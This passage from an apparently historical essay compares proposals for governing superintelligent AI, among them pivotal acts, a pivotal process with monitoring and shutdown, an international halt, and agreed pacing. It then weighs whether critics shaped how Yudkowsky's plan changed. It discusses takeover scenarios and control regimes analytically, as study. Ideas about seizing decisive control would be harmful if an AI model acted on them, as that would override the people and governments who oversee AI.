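| Common good principle (2014) | Possibly a decisive lead, held by the winning project or a coalition | Possibly for ever | A share of the benefits | The winners would serve only themselves |
| Pivotal act (mid-2010s to 2022) | Enough force to stop all rivals, held by one project | One act, perhaps repeated | Everything except building dangerous AI | An AI should not rule people or choose their future |
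| Pivotal process (2022) | Monitoring and emergency shutdown, held by many states and companies | Open-ended | The same, and a part in running the system | A takeover by one group invites war |
| International halt (2025) | Inspection, backed by force, held by governments | Until people can build AI safely | Existing AI and ordinary computing | No private team has the right to decide for everyone |
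| Agreed pacing (2026) | Evaluation and shared limits, held by developers and governments | As long as they agree | AI development, at a slower pace | Racing makes everyone careless |

### Did the critics change the plan?

A version of the plan may answer an objection without having been influenced by it. The best evidence of influence is an author who names the objection and changes the proposal because of it. If the author gives another reason for the change, the case for influence is weaker. A resemblance alone could easily be a coincidence.

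Critch is the clearest case of an author who named the objection. He gave conflict and distrust as his reasons for wanting many institutions to act instead of one. But he was criticizing the plan, and he did not credit Hanson or the earlier mailing lists in either of his posts. Yudkowsky did not adopt Critch's alternative. Bostrom named violent conflict and unfair distribution among his reasons for collaboration, so he took concerns like Hanson's and Hibbard's seriously, though this does not show that he got them from either man.

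Goertzel named more of the decentralists' objections than anyone else, including those about world government and trust in the builders, but wrote that none had struck him as "compelling". He offered an open, democratic project as a reply to one of them, but did not say that any had changed his design. He attributed the 200-year limit to his own dislike of permanent restraint. He called himself a rebel who hated bosses, so he may have thought of the limit without a critic suggesting it.

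Some authors gave another reason for changing the plan. The most important case is the change from a sovereign to a limited AI, because Yudkowsky made it himself. Arbital attributes this change to the difficulty of building a sovereign, including the difficulty of describing everything people value, and *AGI Ruin* gives the same explanation more bluntly. Yudkowsky and Soares later wanted everyone to halt because they thought nobody could control what a superintelligent AI would want, and MIRI said that it had lost confidence in finishing the research in time. Goertzel chose a Nanny because he thought Friendly AI was far beyond current science.

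Some later proposals resemble earlier ones without clearly deriving from them. An AI that asks its users before acting somewhat resembles Karnofsky's tool, but Arbital's article on task-directed AI does not mention him. The chip controls of 2025 resemble Hibbard's of 2003, though anyone who wants to limit AI hardware is likely to think of counting chips. Amodei's call for pacing recalls Hanson's advice to avoid an all-out race, but Amodei's stated reason was that AI across the industry was starting to improve itself.

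The stated reasons therefore favour a rival explanation, that the plan became narrower because specifying good values proved too hard. The order of the changes also supports this. If complaints about authority had moved Yudkowsky, later versions of the plan should have given other people more say, but the change to a limited AI gave them less. CEV would at least have consulted a prediction of everybody's wishes, whereas a task-directed AI obeys its operators, and Arbital warned that this would tempt them. The change is much easier to explain if Yudkowsky had concluded that CEV was too difficult to build than if he was trying to satisfy Hibbard.

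The treaty is harder to interpret because it both narrows the plan and gives other people more say. Yudkowsky's stated reason is enough to explain why he turned to governments, whether or not he had come to accept their authority. If no team can build a safe AI, no team can use one to stop the others, and only governments have the inspectors and armies to do so.

Stated reasons can be incomplete, and years of argument may have influenced people in ways they never wrote down. Critics had also objected that the plan was too hard before MIRI gave that explanation itself. Bone complained in 2001 that nothing showed anyone could build a Friendly AI, and in 2012 Karnofsky gave even a carefully checked design less than a 10 per cent chance of turning out well. Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky shows that the institute took such doubts seriously. Yudkowsky eventually reached a similar conclusion,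 but he gave his own technical arguments for it and did not credit Bone or Karnofsky.
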